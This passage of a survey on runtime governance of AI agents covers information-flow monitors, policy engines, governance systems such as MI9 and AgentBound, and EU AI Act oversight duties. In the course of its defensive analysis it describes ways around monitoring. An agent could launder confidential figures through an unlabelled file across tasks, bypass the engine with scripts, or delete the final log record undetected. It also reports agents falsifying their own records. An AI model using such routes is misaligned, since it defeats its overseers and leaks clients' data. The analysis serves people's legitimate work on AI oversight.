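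### Why one path cannot show influence

The client ultimately wants to keep confidential information from influencing what outsiders receive. Neither kind of monitor can check this from one path. Suppose agent A calculates the growth forecast from sales figures alone, while agent B adjusts its forecast if the database shows a pending deal.

| | Forecast if a deal is pending | Forecast if there is no deal |
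|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12% | 12% |
| Agent B | 12% | 8% |

In a quarter with a pending deal, both agents query the database, write "12%" and send the email. Their actions are identical, but only agent B's email reveals anything about the deal. An engine that checks only those actions must treat both agents the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. The agents' written reasoning would not reliably distinguish them either.

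To tell the agents apart, the engine would have to know what each would have sent if the secret had been different. Security researchers call the requirement noninterference. For an agent whose output varies at random, it can be written as

$$\Pr(\text{email} = e \mid x, k) = \Pr(\text{email} = e \mid x, k')$$

for every possible email $e$, every set of non-secret inputs $x$ and every pair of secrets $k$ and $k'$. As *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) explains, this compares all the paths that have different secrets and otherwise identical inputs, so no language that describes one path at a time can express it.

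*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such requirements. An ordinary rule divides individual paths into allowed and forbidden ones, while a hyperproperty applies to the whole set of paths a system could produce. A limit on the average response time across all of a system's runs is another example, because whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

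The company could run the agent again with invented deal data and compare the emails. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) includes methods that use multiple runs, but reports that they add substantial running time. Because an agent's output varies even when the data stays the same, a few extra runs would give only an estimate of how much the real deal data influenced the email.

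In practice, engines enforce a stricter rule that they can check by looking at a single path. Schneider had already observed this in monitors that claim to prevent information flow. A ban on external email after a query to the deal database stops agent B, but also agent A, whose email was harmless. Kaptein and colleagues' sensitivity score is a graduated version of the same ban, because it depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email reveals.

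Labels can make the approximation more precise. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that combines the labels of everything an agent has seen and checks each tool call against the combined label. Labels can record how trustworthy data is as well as how secret it is, so a rule can also block a payment triggered by text from an unknown website.

Nobody can yet trace which inputs shaped a particular language model output, so *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that the output has to carry the labels of every input. After the agent has read a few databases, everything it writes counts as confidential, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

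*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests using softer labels, which estimate how much an output reveals about each input, and letting people approve the release of particular information. Softer labels would block less, but they replace a guarantee with an estimate. Other designs replace confidential data with variables that software can track. This suits an agent that only has to move a figure from one file to another, but not one making a forecast, because the model has to interpret the figure.

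Labels can also miss real leaks. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports tests in which an existing label-based system missed 23 of 40 cases where information travelled through the agent's decisions instead of through copied text. The system also raised an alarm in 94 of 140 cases where no information had passed from source to destination. Labels can clearly produce both kinds of error, but the exact rates warrant caution because the researchers built these tests to evaluate their own competing tracker.

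### Duties, waivers and conflicting rules

An engine that only allows or blocks actions leaves out much of what organisations put in their rules. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) uses deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, to write four kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example for the reporting agent |
|---|---|
| Permission | It may email reports to clients |
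| Prohibition | It must not send deal data outside the company |
| Obligation | It must tell the compliance officer within an hour of sending a report |
| Waiver ("dispensation") | It need not do so if the recipient is the company's auditor |

One of Joshi and colleagues' examples combines a prohibition, a permission, a duty and a waiver. A payments agent must not make a high-value payment on its own, but it may make one with approval from the treasury. The approved payment creates a duty to file a report with the American authorities within 15 days. A waiver removes that duty for certain exempt customers, but it does not allow a payment that the rules forbid.

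Whenever the engine allows an action that creates an obligation, it records the obligation, sets a deadline, and alerts someone if the deadline passes. It cannot make the agent file the report, for the same reason that Schneider's monitors cannot guarantee that a client gets an answer on time. A company can avoid this limit for some duties by requiring the agent to fulfill them before it acts. If the agent has to notify the compliance officer before it sends the report, the engine can check for the notice before allowing the report. This doesn't work for a duty to report the outcome of an action.

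Rules written by different people can also conflict. A company might forbid all exports of regulated data, while its compliance office allows them for agents with a signed approval. Joshi and colleagues' system lets the company state which rule takes priority, and someone with higher authority can control that choice. They contrast this with two widely used engines. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, while in OPA the result depends on the order in which it loads the rules.

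Cedar's approach is less flexible, since the company would have to write the exception into the prohibition. But it protects better against a careless permission, because with explicit priorities a single mistake could override a ban across the whole company. Joshi and colleagues limit other mistakes by denying anything that no rule expressly permits.

They also argue that existing engines mostly cannot express rules like these. This is somewhat overstated for obligations, because they describe a workaround in which a separate rule checks for the required step. Their prototype reached each decision in under 10 milliseconds on one machine, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. But it only simulated verifying approvals, so it did not test whether an agent could forge one.

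### Turning a norm into code

Someone still has to write the right rule. "Do not disclose confidential deal information" is clear enough for most employees, but a rule engine needs a test it can apply to an action, and every obvious test gets some cases wrong.

| Possible rule | Harmless email it blocks | Leak it allows |
|---|---|---|
| No external email after reading the deal database | A holiday notice sent later in the task | Deal data that the agent found in a colleague's email |
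| No external email that names a company in a pending deal | A routine invoice to that company | A forecast that the deal has changed |
| No external email that a judge model considers confidential | Any email the judge wrongly flags | Any leak the judge fails to notice |

Schneider warned that a ban on sending works only if the rule covers every way to send, including ones deep in the system. A rule that names only email would not stop the reporting agent from sharing a document, inviting an outsider to a meeting or typing the figures into a web search.

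One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies has this kind of gap. It requires human approval before a high-risk agent acts outside the company, but checks only whether an approval step appears anywhere in the path. Under this rule, approving a harmless email at step 5 also allows the agent to leak the forecast at step 20. The rule should require approval of the particular message.

When a rule depends on meaning, the engine can be no more accurate than the model that judges whether the rule applies. Ray tested 23 judge models on 132 short instructions, of which 35 were attackers' goals. When he set each judge's threshold so that it should miss no more than 5 per cent of the attacks, every judge had to block everything. This is probably because each threshold was set using only about 18 attacks. With so few examples, the method cannot certify a miss rate below one in 19, or 5.3 per cent,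 however good the judge is. With a 10 per cent target, Gemma-2-9B, which no other judge significantly outperformed, missed 1 per cent of attacks but blocked 78 per cent of harmless instructions.

Ray also placed judges in front of a working agent. Over 949 runs, a strict judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. It blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, five attacks succeeded only with this judge and 34 only without it. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the five. But a blocked agent may well try something else, so a company cannot work out the effect of a new rule just by applying it to old logs.

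Joshi and colleagues leave open how to translate written norms into rules. They suggest that a language model could draft the rules and formal methods could check them. Such checks can find contradictions, but they can't establish that "deal data" means the same thing in the code as in the client's contract.

Software also cannot check everything about the rules themselves. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a given rule will ever block anything. The check is possible in a restricted language where counters only go up, which can still express spending caps and a ban on sending after a user withdraws access.

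Kaptein and colleagues recommend that companies adapt tested templates and first run each new rule in a mode that records violations without blocking them. A rule that would block too much will soon stand out in those records, but one that allows too much is harder to notice because someone has to recognise the leaks it failed to flag.

### Actions that bypass the engine

These results all assume that every relevant action passes through the engine, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. Schneider adds that the program must not be able to tamper with its monitor. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) similarly states that a safeguard for an AI system can suppress only events that the system controls, and can base its decisions only on what it observes.

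An agent that can write and run code may escape both conditions. It could write a script that queries the deal database and emails the result, and the engine might detect only one step, "run script". Kaptein and colleagues accept that complete interception is an unproven assumption about how the company has built its systems. They recommend limiting the agent's ability to run code or confining the code to a controlled environment. The company could also keep the email password where only the engine can use it, so that a script cannot send a message directly.

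Kaptein and colleagues also distinguish enforced compliance from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine and could skip the call. Only enforced compliance supports a guarantee. A company that hires another firm's agent may get neither, because it may receive only logs after the agent has acted. If the engine breaks down, the company has to choose between stopping all its agents and letting them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the agents the only acceptable default where the law requires such guarantees.

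With several agents, the engine can check every action and still use outdated information. If the advisory agent reads the deal data and the trading agent acts a moment later, the shared record may not yet show that the advisory agent read the data. Making every check wait for the latest record would prevent this but slow the agents down, so Kaptein and colleagues would reserve it for the most sensitive barriers.

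They also assume that agents do not plan ways around the rules, which they considered reasonable for the agents of March 2026. That assumption has looked weaker since July, when agents falsified some of their own records during the attack on Hugging Face. An agent could defeat the example policies with a simpler method, because the shared record stores the highest sensitivity level separately for each active task. The agent could copy the deal figures into an unlabelled file, finish its task, and email the file during the next task, when the data policy would give the email a score of 0.

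## What governance systems claim to solve and what their tests show

To prevent the leaked email, a company would need a policy engine and someone to grant the agent's permissions, keep its records, decide on exceptions and repair mistakes. A governance system combines the software and procedures for all of this. Researchers, companies and lawyers proposed at least six such systems in 2025 and 2026. Three come with test results, all from artificial cases.

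### Detecting a violation and stopping it

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a system for supervising agents while they run. They developed it in the model risk management group of the bank Barclays. MI9 has six components:

- A risk index sets how closely to supervise each agent.
- A common event format covers changes of goal, memory lookups and messages between agents, as well as tool calls.
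- An authorisation monitor reconsiders an agent's permissions when its goal changes.
- A conformance engine checks sequences of steps against rules, much like the path policies of Kaptein and colleagues.
- A drift detector compares an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour under the same goal.
- A containment system responds in four degrees, from closer monitoring to isolation with simulated tools.

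The index covers three qualities: autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent carries over between sessions). Each has four criteria $s$, scored from 0 to 3, so the index is the total divided by 36:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\sum_{c=1}^{4}s_{d,c}$$

If the reporting agent got full marks for autonomy but could not learn or remember anything, it would score $12/36 = 0.33$. That would put it in the second-lowest of four tiers, even though it could send the leaked email without asking anyone. The index reflects what an agent can do, and Wang and colleagues leave the stakes, such as how sensitive its data is, to a separate score that each organisation has to design.

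MI9 was tested on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack. On average, it detected 99.81 per cent of violations and raised almost no false alarms. Two combinations of existing monitoring tools with a policy engine detected 93.98 and 68.52 per cent. But MI9 blocked only 57.8 per cent of attempted violations, so about four in ten went ahead. The other two systems blocked 11.6 and 2.0 per cent.

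In one of the paper's examples, software can detect a violation without preventing it. When an agent calls the bank-transfer tool, a 60-second timer starts, and the engine reports a violation if no manager approves in time. Unless something holds the transfer for that minute, the money may be gone before the engine reports the violation.

Even the detection figure is weak evidence about real agents. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the governance logs and calculated the scores. Wang and colleagues point out that MI9's own checks follow fixed rules and need no language model, but because a model wrote the logs, the test does not show that those checks would catch the same events in a running agent. The competing tools also did not receive the events about goals and reasoning that MI9 relies on, which accounts for part of its lead. The scenarios were also a poor match for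 what MI9 is designed to do. Only nine involved privilege escalation, which MI9 is meant to prevent, while 111 involved data poisoning, although the paper excludes harms that come from training data.

Wang and colleagues say that MI9 still needs validation in live systems and tests against attackers who target MI9 itself. They also warn that it may have little information to use when an agent runs behind another company's interface, because it would receive mainly the agent's actions and not the steps that led to them.

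*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) criticises monitoring tools for recording what agents do without enforcing anything. Its system, GAAT, adds governance information to the agents' event records, checks these against rules and intervenes in graduated steps. GAAT had a more realistic test, in a live online-shopping system with five agents. It prevented 98.3 per cent of violations across 5,000 synthetic test flows, compared with 78.8 per cent for checks only at each agent's boundary, in the style of the NeMo Guardrails software. GAAT typically took 8.4 milliseconds to detect a violation and 127 milliseconds to act on it.

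The test used running agents, but the researchers supplied the violations. The 98.3 per cent prevention rate is therefore informative only to the extent that those violations resemble what agents do wrong unprompted. The rate also means little unless we know how many legitimate actions the system blocked.

### Limiting authority and proving what the rules were

When one agent delegates to another, an ordinary permission check usually considers only the latest caller. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes to check the whole chain. An agent's effective authority is what every member of the chain is allowed to do:

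$$K_{\text{effective}} = K_1 \cap K_2 \cap \cdots \cap K_n$$

Suppose a finance director has permission to read sales data, read deal data and email clients. The director gives all three permissions to a reporting agent, which passes only the permission to read sales data to an agent that draws charts. Even if a malicious instruction took over the charting agent, that agent could not read the deal data.

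This would not have prevented the original leak, because the reporting agent held every permission it used. For such cases, Tallam adds rules that depend on earlier steps in the session, such as the ban on external email after a query to the deal database. One "plane" makes these decisions and four others (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry them out. The system can allow, deny, pause, escalate, narrow, modify or defer an action, or roll it back.

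Tallam also ties approval to an action's effect. If large refunds need approval, a support agent might issue several small credits instead. Under Tallam's scheme, any action that gives away money needs approval, whichever tool the agent uses.

Tallam built the decision-making core and tested it with simulated agents and infrastructure. In 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, the software always calculated the right authority, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator did not hold. A decision took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average. These results show that the core meets its specification, but Tallam does not present them as an evaluation of a full system.

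Tallam tested the log by deleting one record at random in each of 2,000 trials, and a plain hash chain revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions. It missed every deletion of the last record, since no later record depends on it. In the three-entry log of the quarterly report, someone could remove the entry for the sent email and leave two entries that still fit together. Recording the chain's latest fingerprint separately raised detection to 100 per cent. The 88.2 per cent mostly reflects the length of the test logs. Missing about one deletion in 8.5 implies logs of eight or nine records. In a log of 1,000 records, a random deletion would almost never hit the last one, but someone covering up a leak would choose which record to delete.

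The architecture depends heavily on what the software that runs the agent exposes. Tallam identifies seven points at which a governance system could intervene, from planning to logging. All current agent software exposes the point just before a tool call, but little of it exposes the plan. If the software exposes only the tool call, the system can intervene at only one of the seven points.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, focus on actions that an agent has permission to take but its owner would not want. Their system, AgentBound, consults three authorities. The delegation record states what the agent may access. A "constitution" signed by the owner states how it should behave, and a contract from the website or service states what each action does and whether anyone can undo it. The strictest verdict wins:

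$$v = \max(v_{\text{delegation}},\, v_{\text{constitution}},\, v_{\text{site}}), \qquad \text{permit} < \text{review} < \text{deny}$$

In the paper's example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. The delegation permits the launch but the constitution calls for review, so the campaign can't launch until a person reviews it.

AgentBound then issues a receipt that names the exact version of each document behind the decision. The agent and the governance service both sign the receipt. An auditor can later retrieve those versions and recalculate the verdict, even if the rules have since changed.

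Recalculation shows that the engine applied the rules correctly, but not that the rules were adequate. If the owner forgot to mention deal data, AgentBound would permit the leaked email and issue a valid receipt for it. Kaul and colleagues accept that the system is only as good as its constitutions and site contracts. AgentBound also cannot detect malicious instructions in what the agent reads, and it offers no protection if an agent can bypass it or someone steals the signing keys.

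Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but published no results. Each test case comes with a predetermined correct verdict, so the benchmark would measure how reliably the engine applies a constitution, but not how well real constitutions express what their owners want.

### Earning autonomy and naming a responsible person

In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose that agents should earn independence in four stages. An agent first gives advice, then works jointly with people, then acts under supervision, and finally acts alone within set rules. The pillars are transparency (records of the agent's activity), accountability (records that attribute each decision) and trustworthiness (human approval of risky actions). Bovens's definition of accountability requires someone to answer to a forum, so records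 that attribute decisions are evidence for accountability but do not establish it on their own.

The framework ties each promotion to demonstrated reliability but sets no threshold. Lower failure rates take much more evidence to demonstrate. After 300 tasks without a failure, an agent's true failure rate could plausibly still be as high as 1 per cent, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and a reviewer would have to check each one well enough to notice a failure.

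Cheng and colleagues illustrate the framework with an agent that answers customers' emails, and state that the example is neither a production deployment nor an empirical evaluation. It still reveals some practical difficulties. The approval request goes to the person who started the task, who may be keen to finish it. The paper's table of policies lists reading credential files as blocked, but the sample code lets a person approve it. A company that made the same mistake would be running a system that didn't match its written policy.

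In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on legal responsibility. They argue that technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had access, but not who is legally responsible for it. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry links every AI system to at least one identified person or company. Machine-readable legal documents attached to the registry entry govern what the system may do. Each time the system acts, software evaluates these documents together with the law in force at that time.

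A client whose deal had leaked could use the registry to find someone to approach, which would help with the problem of many hands. The registry would not settle how the model developer, deployer, finance department and tool provider should divide the blame. Blycha and colleagues say the framework's limits include drafting and participants outside it, and they list empirical validation among the open questions.

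| System | Main parts | Problem it addresses | Evaluation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI9 | Risk index, event format, authorisation, sequence rules, drift detection, containment | Risky behaviour that emerges while an agent runs | 1,033 synthetic scenarios: 99.81% detected, 57.8% blocked | Language models produced the logs and scores |
| GAAT | Event records, rule engine, graduated enforcement, signed records | Monitoring that does not enforce rules | Live five-agent system, 5,000 synthetic flows: 98.3% prevented | Researchers supplied the violations |
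| Five-plane architecture | One deciding layer, four enforcing layers, delegation chains, evidence log | Authority that spreads through delegation | Tests of the core in simulation: 5,000 of 5,000 chains correct | Agent software exposes few points for intervention |
| AgentBound | Three authorities, signed receipts, renewable delegation | Permitted actions that the owner would not want | Benchmark design, no results | Depends on well-written constitutions |
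| Three-Pillar framework | Activity records, decision records, human approval | Moving safely towards more autonomy | None; illustrative email agent | Depends on policies and thresholds that users set |
| AULA | Registry, machine-readable legal documents, checks at the time of each act | Unclear legal responsibility | Empirical validation still an open question | Participants outside the framework |

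### What 63 public sources reveal

These designs include much more on permissions and records than on correcting problems afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo's full audit results show the same imbalance across 63 public sources.

| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the agent's access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
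| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the work | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Some rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one source. The large second column partly reflects strict scoring. A promise of human oversight counted as only partly visible unless the source explained when a person would step in and for which actions. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery because it does not undo actions already taken, such as sending an email. Only one source clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was a general framework for contestable AI, not a description of an agent.

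Shi and DiFranzo used a purposive sample, choosing sources for their usefulness rather than at random. They began with known work on agents, searched academic databases and companies' technical documentation, and kept sources with enough detail to score. Each source had to describe at least one mechanism between the model and the systems it acts on. Control of tool access is such a mechanism, so the selection rule helps explain why it came first. One person did most of the scoring, and there was no independent second scorer to test agreement.

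The audit covers only public information and does not measure how well controls work. A company could clearly document a rollback feature that fails every time someone uses it. The counts support only the conclusion that an outsider can usually learn what an agent can do but rarely how to get a mistake corrected.

### Five conditions for governance that scales

A governance system that copes with today's agents may fail when they work faster. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, models this for software projects. Agents make $r$ changes a day, and each relies on $k$ facts about the project, such as an agreement with another team. A fact is out of date with probability $s$. People can review $c$ changes a day and catch a fraction $d$ of those based on outdated facts. The number that escape review is

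$$E = r\left[1-(1-s)^k\right]\left(1 - d\,\min(1, c/r)\right)$$

If each change relies on five facts, and each fact has a 5 per cent chance of being out of date, about 23 per cent of changes rely on at least one outdated fact. Suppose reviewers can read 100 changes a day and catch 80 per cent of the affected ones they read. At 100 changes a day, between four and five affected changes go undetected. At 400 a day, 72 do, so four times the output produces sixteen times as many undetected changes. If only 1 per cent of facts were out of date, about 16 would go undetected at 400 changes a day.

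All the values except the review capacity and daily totals are Gholinejad's illustrative ones. A change based on an outdated fact is not necessarily wrong, and the model treats reviewers' accuracy as constant, although tired reviewers miss more. Still, the model shows why faster agents can make a fixed review team much less effective. Gholinejad concludes that governance scales with capability only if it meets five conditions, which can also be used to test the six systems.

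The work needed to check each change should fall as the number of changes rises. Automated rules can achieve this, and the speeds reported for GAAT and the five-plane core suggest that computing time is not the obstacle. Human approval is harder to scale. If a system sends 1 per cent of actions to a person for approval, that person receives 100 requests a day at 10,000 daily actions and 1,000 at 100,000. AgentBound's "review" verdict and the Three-Pillar framework's approvals both have this problem unless the share of actions sent for approval falls as volume grows.

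The rules should cover everything the agents take on. The five-plane architecture loses coverage when agent software does not expose its plans, MI9 loses it when an agent runs behind another company's interface, and AULA loses it when nobody registers an agent.

**Currency.** Each fact behind a rule should have a known source, and someone or something should check it before work starts. AgentBound goes furthest towards this by giving an agent that runs every night a new short-lived permission each time, tied to the latest version of its constitution. But the latest version can still be wrong, for instance if the company has moved its deal data to a database that the constitution does not mention. Gholinejad offers some evidence of how often instructions go out of date. Of 452 popular software projects on GitHub, 48.67 per cent had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that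 named locations within the project, between 9.5 and 22 per cent of those locations did not exist, depending on the counting method.

Agents may propose changes to the rules, but accountable people should decide on them. AgentBound requires the owner to sign the constitution, and AULA links each agent to a legal person. The Three-Pillar framework lets a company reduce human oversight as an agent's record improves, so it meets this condition only if a named person decides on each reduction.

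**Learning.** The system should improve with experience, but no single session should be able to set rules for later ones. Learning is the least developed of the five. Cheng and colleagues leave learning from approvals and incidents to future work, and Kaul and colleagues do the same for constitutions that adapt. MI9's drift detector does learn what is normal for each agent, but if it learned from a period of undetected misbehaviour, it would treat that misbehaviour as normal.

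Gholinejad has released a tool called OSTEON to put the conditions into practice, but he reports no evidence yet of its effect.

### Correct by the rules and still wrong

The six systems can check whether the reporting agent was allowed to send its forecast, but not whether the forecast is good. Tallam concedes that an agent that proposes poor but authorised actions will keep doing so. In one of Tallam's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up my calendar" and it cancels meetings the user wanted to keep. A rule can require approval for more than a certain number of cancellations, but it cannot identify which meetings mattered to the user.

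This limits what the systems contribute to scalable oversight. They help with volume and speed, because software can apply a stated rule to every action. But they do little when work is too difficult for the overseer to judge, which is the problem debate and amplification are meant to solve.

Adding a language model as a judge lets a governance system handle vaguer questions than fixed rules can, but it also introduces the model's errors. The Three-Pillar framework uses one to assess ambiguous actions. In its sample log, a model decides whether the agent has finished writing an email, which ordinary software could record directly. Ray's experiments showed that a strict judge can have serious drawbacks, and a judge that resembles the agent may share its blind spots. Systems with fixed rules avoid these problems when they make decisions, but they still need someone or something to label confidential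 data beforehand.

Gholinejad suggests that people should verify the decisions and agreements that changes must respect instead of trying to verify every change, since the decisions and agreements are shorter and far fewer. He marks this as an opinion. This approach would make better use of reviewers' time, but a forecast can respect every agreement and still be badly wrong.

Defenders of these systems can reply that an overseer does not need to know whether work is correct in order to limit the damage. Suppose an agent pays invoices that are too complicated for anyone to check. If the company allows at most 20 payments a day, of no more than £500 each, then

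$$\text{daily loss} \le 20 \times £500 = £10{,}000$$

This holds whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or deceptive, and however much more capable it is than its overseer. No judge of the agent's work can currently offer a comparable guarantee. The limit must cover every way of moving money, so Tallam ties approval to the effect rather than the tool. The limit also restricts a reliable agent as much as an unreliable one.

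The reply is persuasive where the agent's own action causes the harm, such as a payment, a deletion or a disclosure, but much weaker where people act on what the agent tells them. A ban on external email would keep a wrong forecast inside the company, but the directors could still base a £5 million investment on it. Every step the agent took would be permitted, so a log of violations would not record the loss. When people will rely on an agent's advice, analysis or code, a company needs to check the work itself as well as limit what the agent can do.

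### What a field test would have to measure

None of the published results shows that a governance system reduces harm in a company's ordinary work. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning real tasks to agents under either the new system or the company's existing controls. They should compare whole tasks, because a blocked agent may try something else. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish between documented controls, controls that researchers observe in use, and controls that change outcomes, and a field test should look for changed outcomes.

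Serious harm is rare, so an experiment would need many tasks to show that a new system reduces it. Suppose one task in 1,000 causes harm under the existing controls and the new system halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the experiment would need about 47,000 tasks in each group. Few companies could inspect that many closely. Researchers could therefore plant violations to get enough cases to measure, and have experts examine a random sample of ordinary tasks for other harms. The experts should not know which system governed each task.

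Several outcomes matter, and a single score would hide the trade-offs between them:

- how many violations the system stopped before they took effect, counted separately from those it only detected
- how many legitimate actions it blocked, and how many tasks the agents completed
- how much time people spent on reviews, and whether they caught fewer planted violations as the day went on
- how accurate the finished work was, according to experts who judged it without seeing the system's verdicts
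- how long it took to discover and repair the mistakes that got through

Repeating the test with more tasks, and then with a more capable agent, would show whether the system meets the cost and coverage conditions. The test should also include some agents instructed to evade the controls, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own records without being asked to.

Tests should also include the people an agent affects. Shi and DiFranzo propose complaint audits, in which researchers check whether someone who never used the agent receives notice, finds the responsible organisation and gets a correction. To test the reporting agent, researchers could have a volunteer play the client, with only a copy of the leaked email. They would record whether the volunteer reached anyone with the power to investigate, and how long that took.

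## Legal duties, outside audits and redress

A client who has only the leaked email might reach a helpful person at the company, but that person can stop replying unless the law requires the company to answer. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the builders and users of AI systems. It entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act is poorly suited to agents.

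### Which agents the AI Act covers

Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but its rules on logs, human oversight and deployers' conduct apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has an intended purpose within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and the administration of justice. These rules therefore probably don't apply to the agent that writes the quarterly report, but they do apply to an agent that ranks job applicants for the same company.

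A general-purpose agent could do both high-risk and other tasks, which makes its intended purpose hard to determine. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, such a system is high-risk unless its provider (the company that puts it on the market) excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the provider's materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

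A company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must then help, for example by supplying technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. A finance company that started using its reporting agent for recruitment could therefore have a provider's duties but no right to the original provider's help. Companies may not always know whether a use counts as high-risk. In a 2023 study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, carried out while the Act was still a draft, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI.

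The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Two new prohibitions and a transparency duty for older systems that generate synthetic content apply from 2 December 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute much of the delay to late technical standards, which are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into ones that engineers can test.

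### Records, overseers and deployers

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that they record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but the article does not prescribe a hash chain or any other protection against alteration. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a rejected applicant discovers a pattern of discrimination in the seventh month, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

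Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it "in a safe state". The system must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, given that people assigned to check agent actions for dangers still miss obvious ones.

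Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents certain risks. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers need not put the provider's oversight measures into practice, but their analysis shows only that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms. Article 26 also refers to deployers implementing the oversight measures the provider indicates. A deployer that switched off an approval gate would therefore have a weak defence if the instructions required the gate, and a much better one if they only recommended "appropriate supervision".

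The Act leaves open how much evidence of oversight is enough. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that an agent's deployer needs a recorded decision and reason for every consequential action. The post promotes an open-source tool for recording these and treats Article 14 as a duty on deployers, although the article is addressed to providers. In a reply, Remy Wehrung objects that a more basic question is why anyone gave an agent permission to read, export and delete data. An investigator would need a record of why the agent was given its permissions as well as a log of its actions, because the log does not justify the permissions.

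### Speed, stopping and rollback

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 relies on a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. An agent can act faster than a person can follow, particularly when it works with other agents. If the recruitment agent sends 20 rejections a minute and its overseer takes three minutes to notice a mistake and press the stop button, 60 people will already have received rejections, even though the button works as the law requires.

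Automatic kill-switches have a different weakness, because someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger them. A person can stop an agent for a reason nobody anticipated, but only after noticing that something is wrong. A rollback needs a known safe state to return to. The employer can reopen the 60 applications, but the applicants have already read the emails, and some may have accepted other jobs. Even a prompt halt can leave records inconsistent if the agent has closed a vacancy in one database but not in another.

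Providers can still satisfy Article 14 despite these problems. Its list of abilities applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and a provider can redesign the agent to give people more time. If rejections wait in an outbox until the next morning, the overseer has hours instead of three minutes and can stop the agent before there is anything to undo. The delay makes the agent slower, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent at all. On this reading, the Act limits how freely companies can use agents for high-risk work.

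Providers may also lack the information to design good oversight. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model has to explain the agent's limitations to deployers, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that model developers' disclosure duties are not detailed enough for this. Developers of the most advanced models have separate duties, set out in a voluntary Code of Practice. The code lists loss of control among four risks that every signatory must assess, but offers little guidance on oversight protocols or emergency stops. At the time of the paper, 24 developers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused.

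### When a human overseer makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person has the final say. If the algorithm makes a mistake, the blame tends to fall on that person instead of on the officials who chose the algorithm or the company that sold it.

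Suppose a city uses an agent to assess benefit claims and asks each caseworker to approve 200 assessments in a seven-hour day, which leaves about two minutes for each claim. A caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal has formally made the decision, and the city can discipline the caseworker without reconsidering the agent or the workload.

Green proposed replacing this reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the particular decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public and its representatives had reviewed and approved its case. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system. In the benefits example, the city would have to show that caseworkers can catch wrongful refusals in two minutes.

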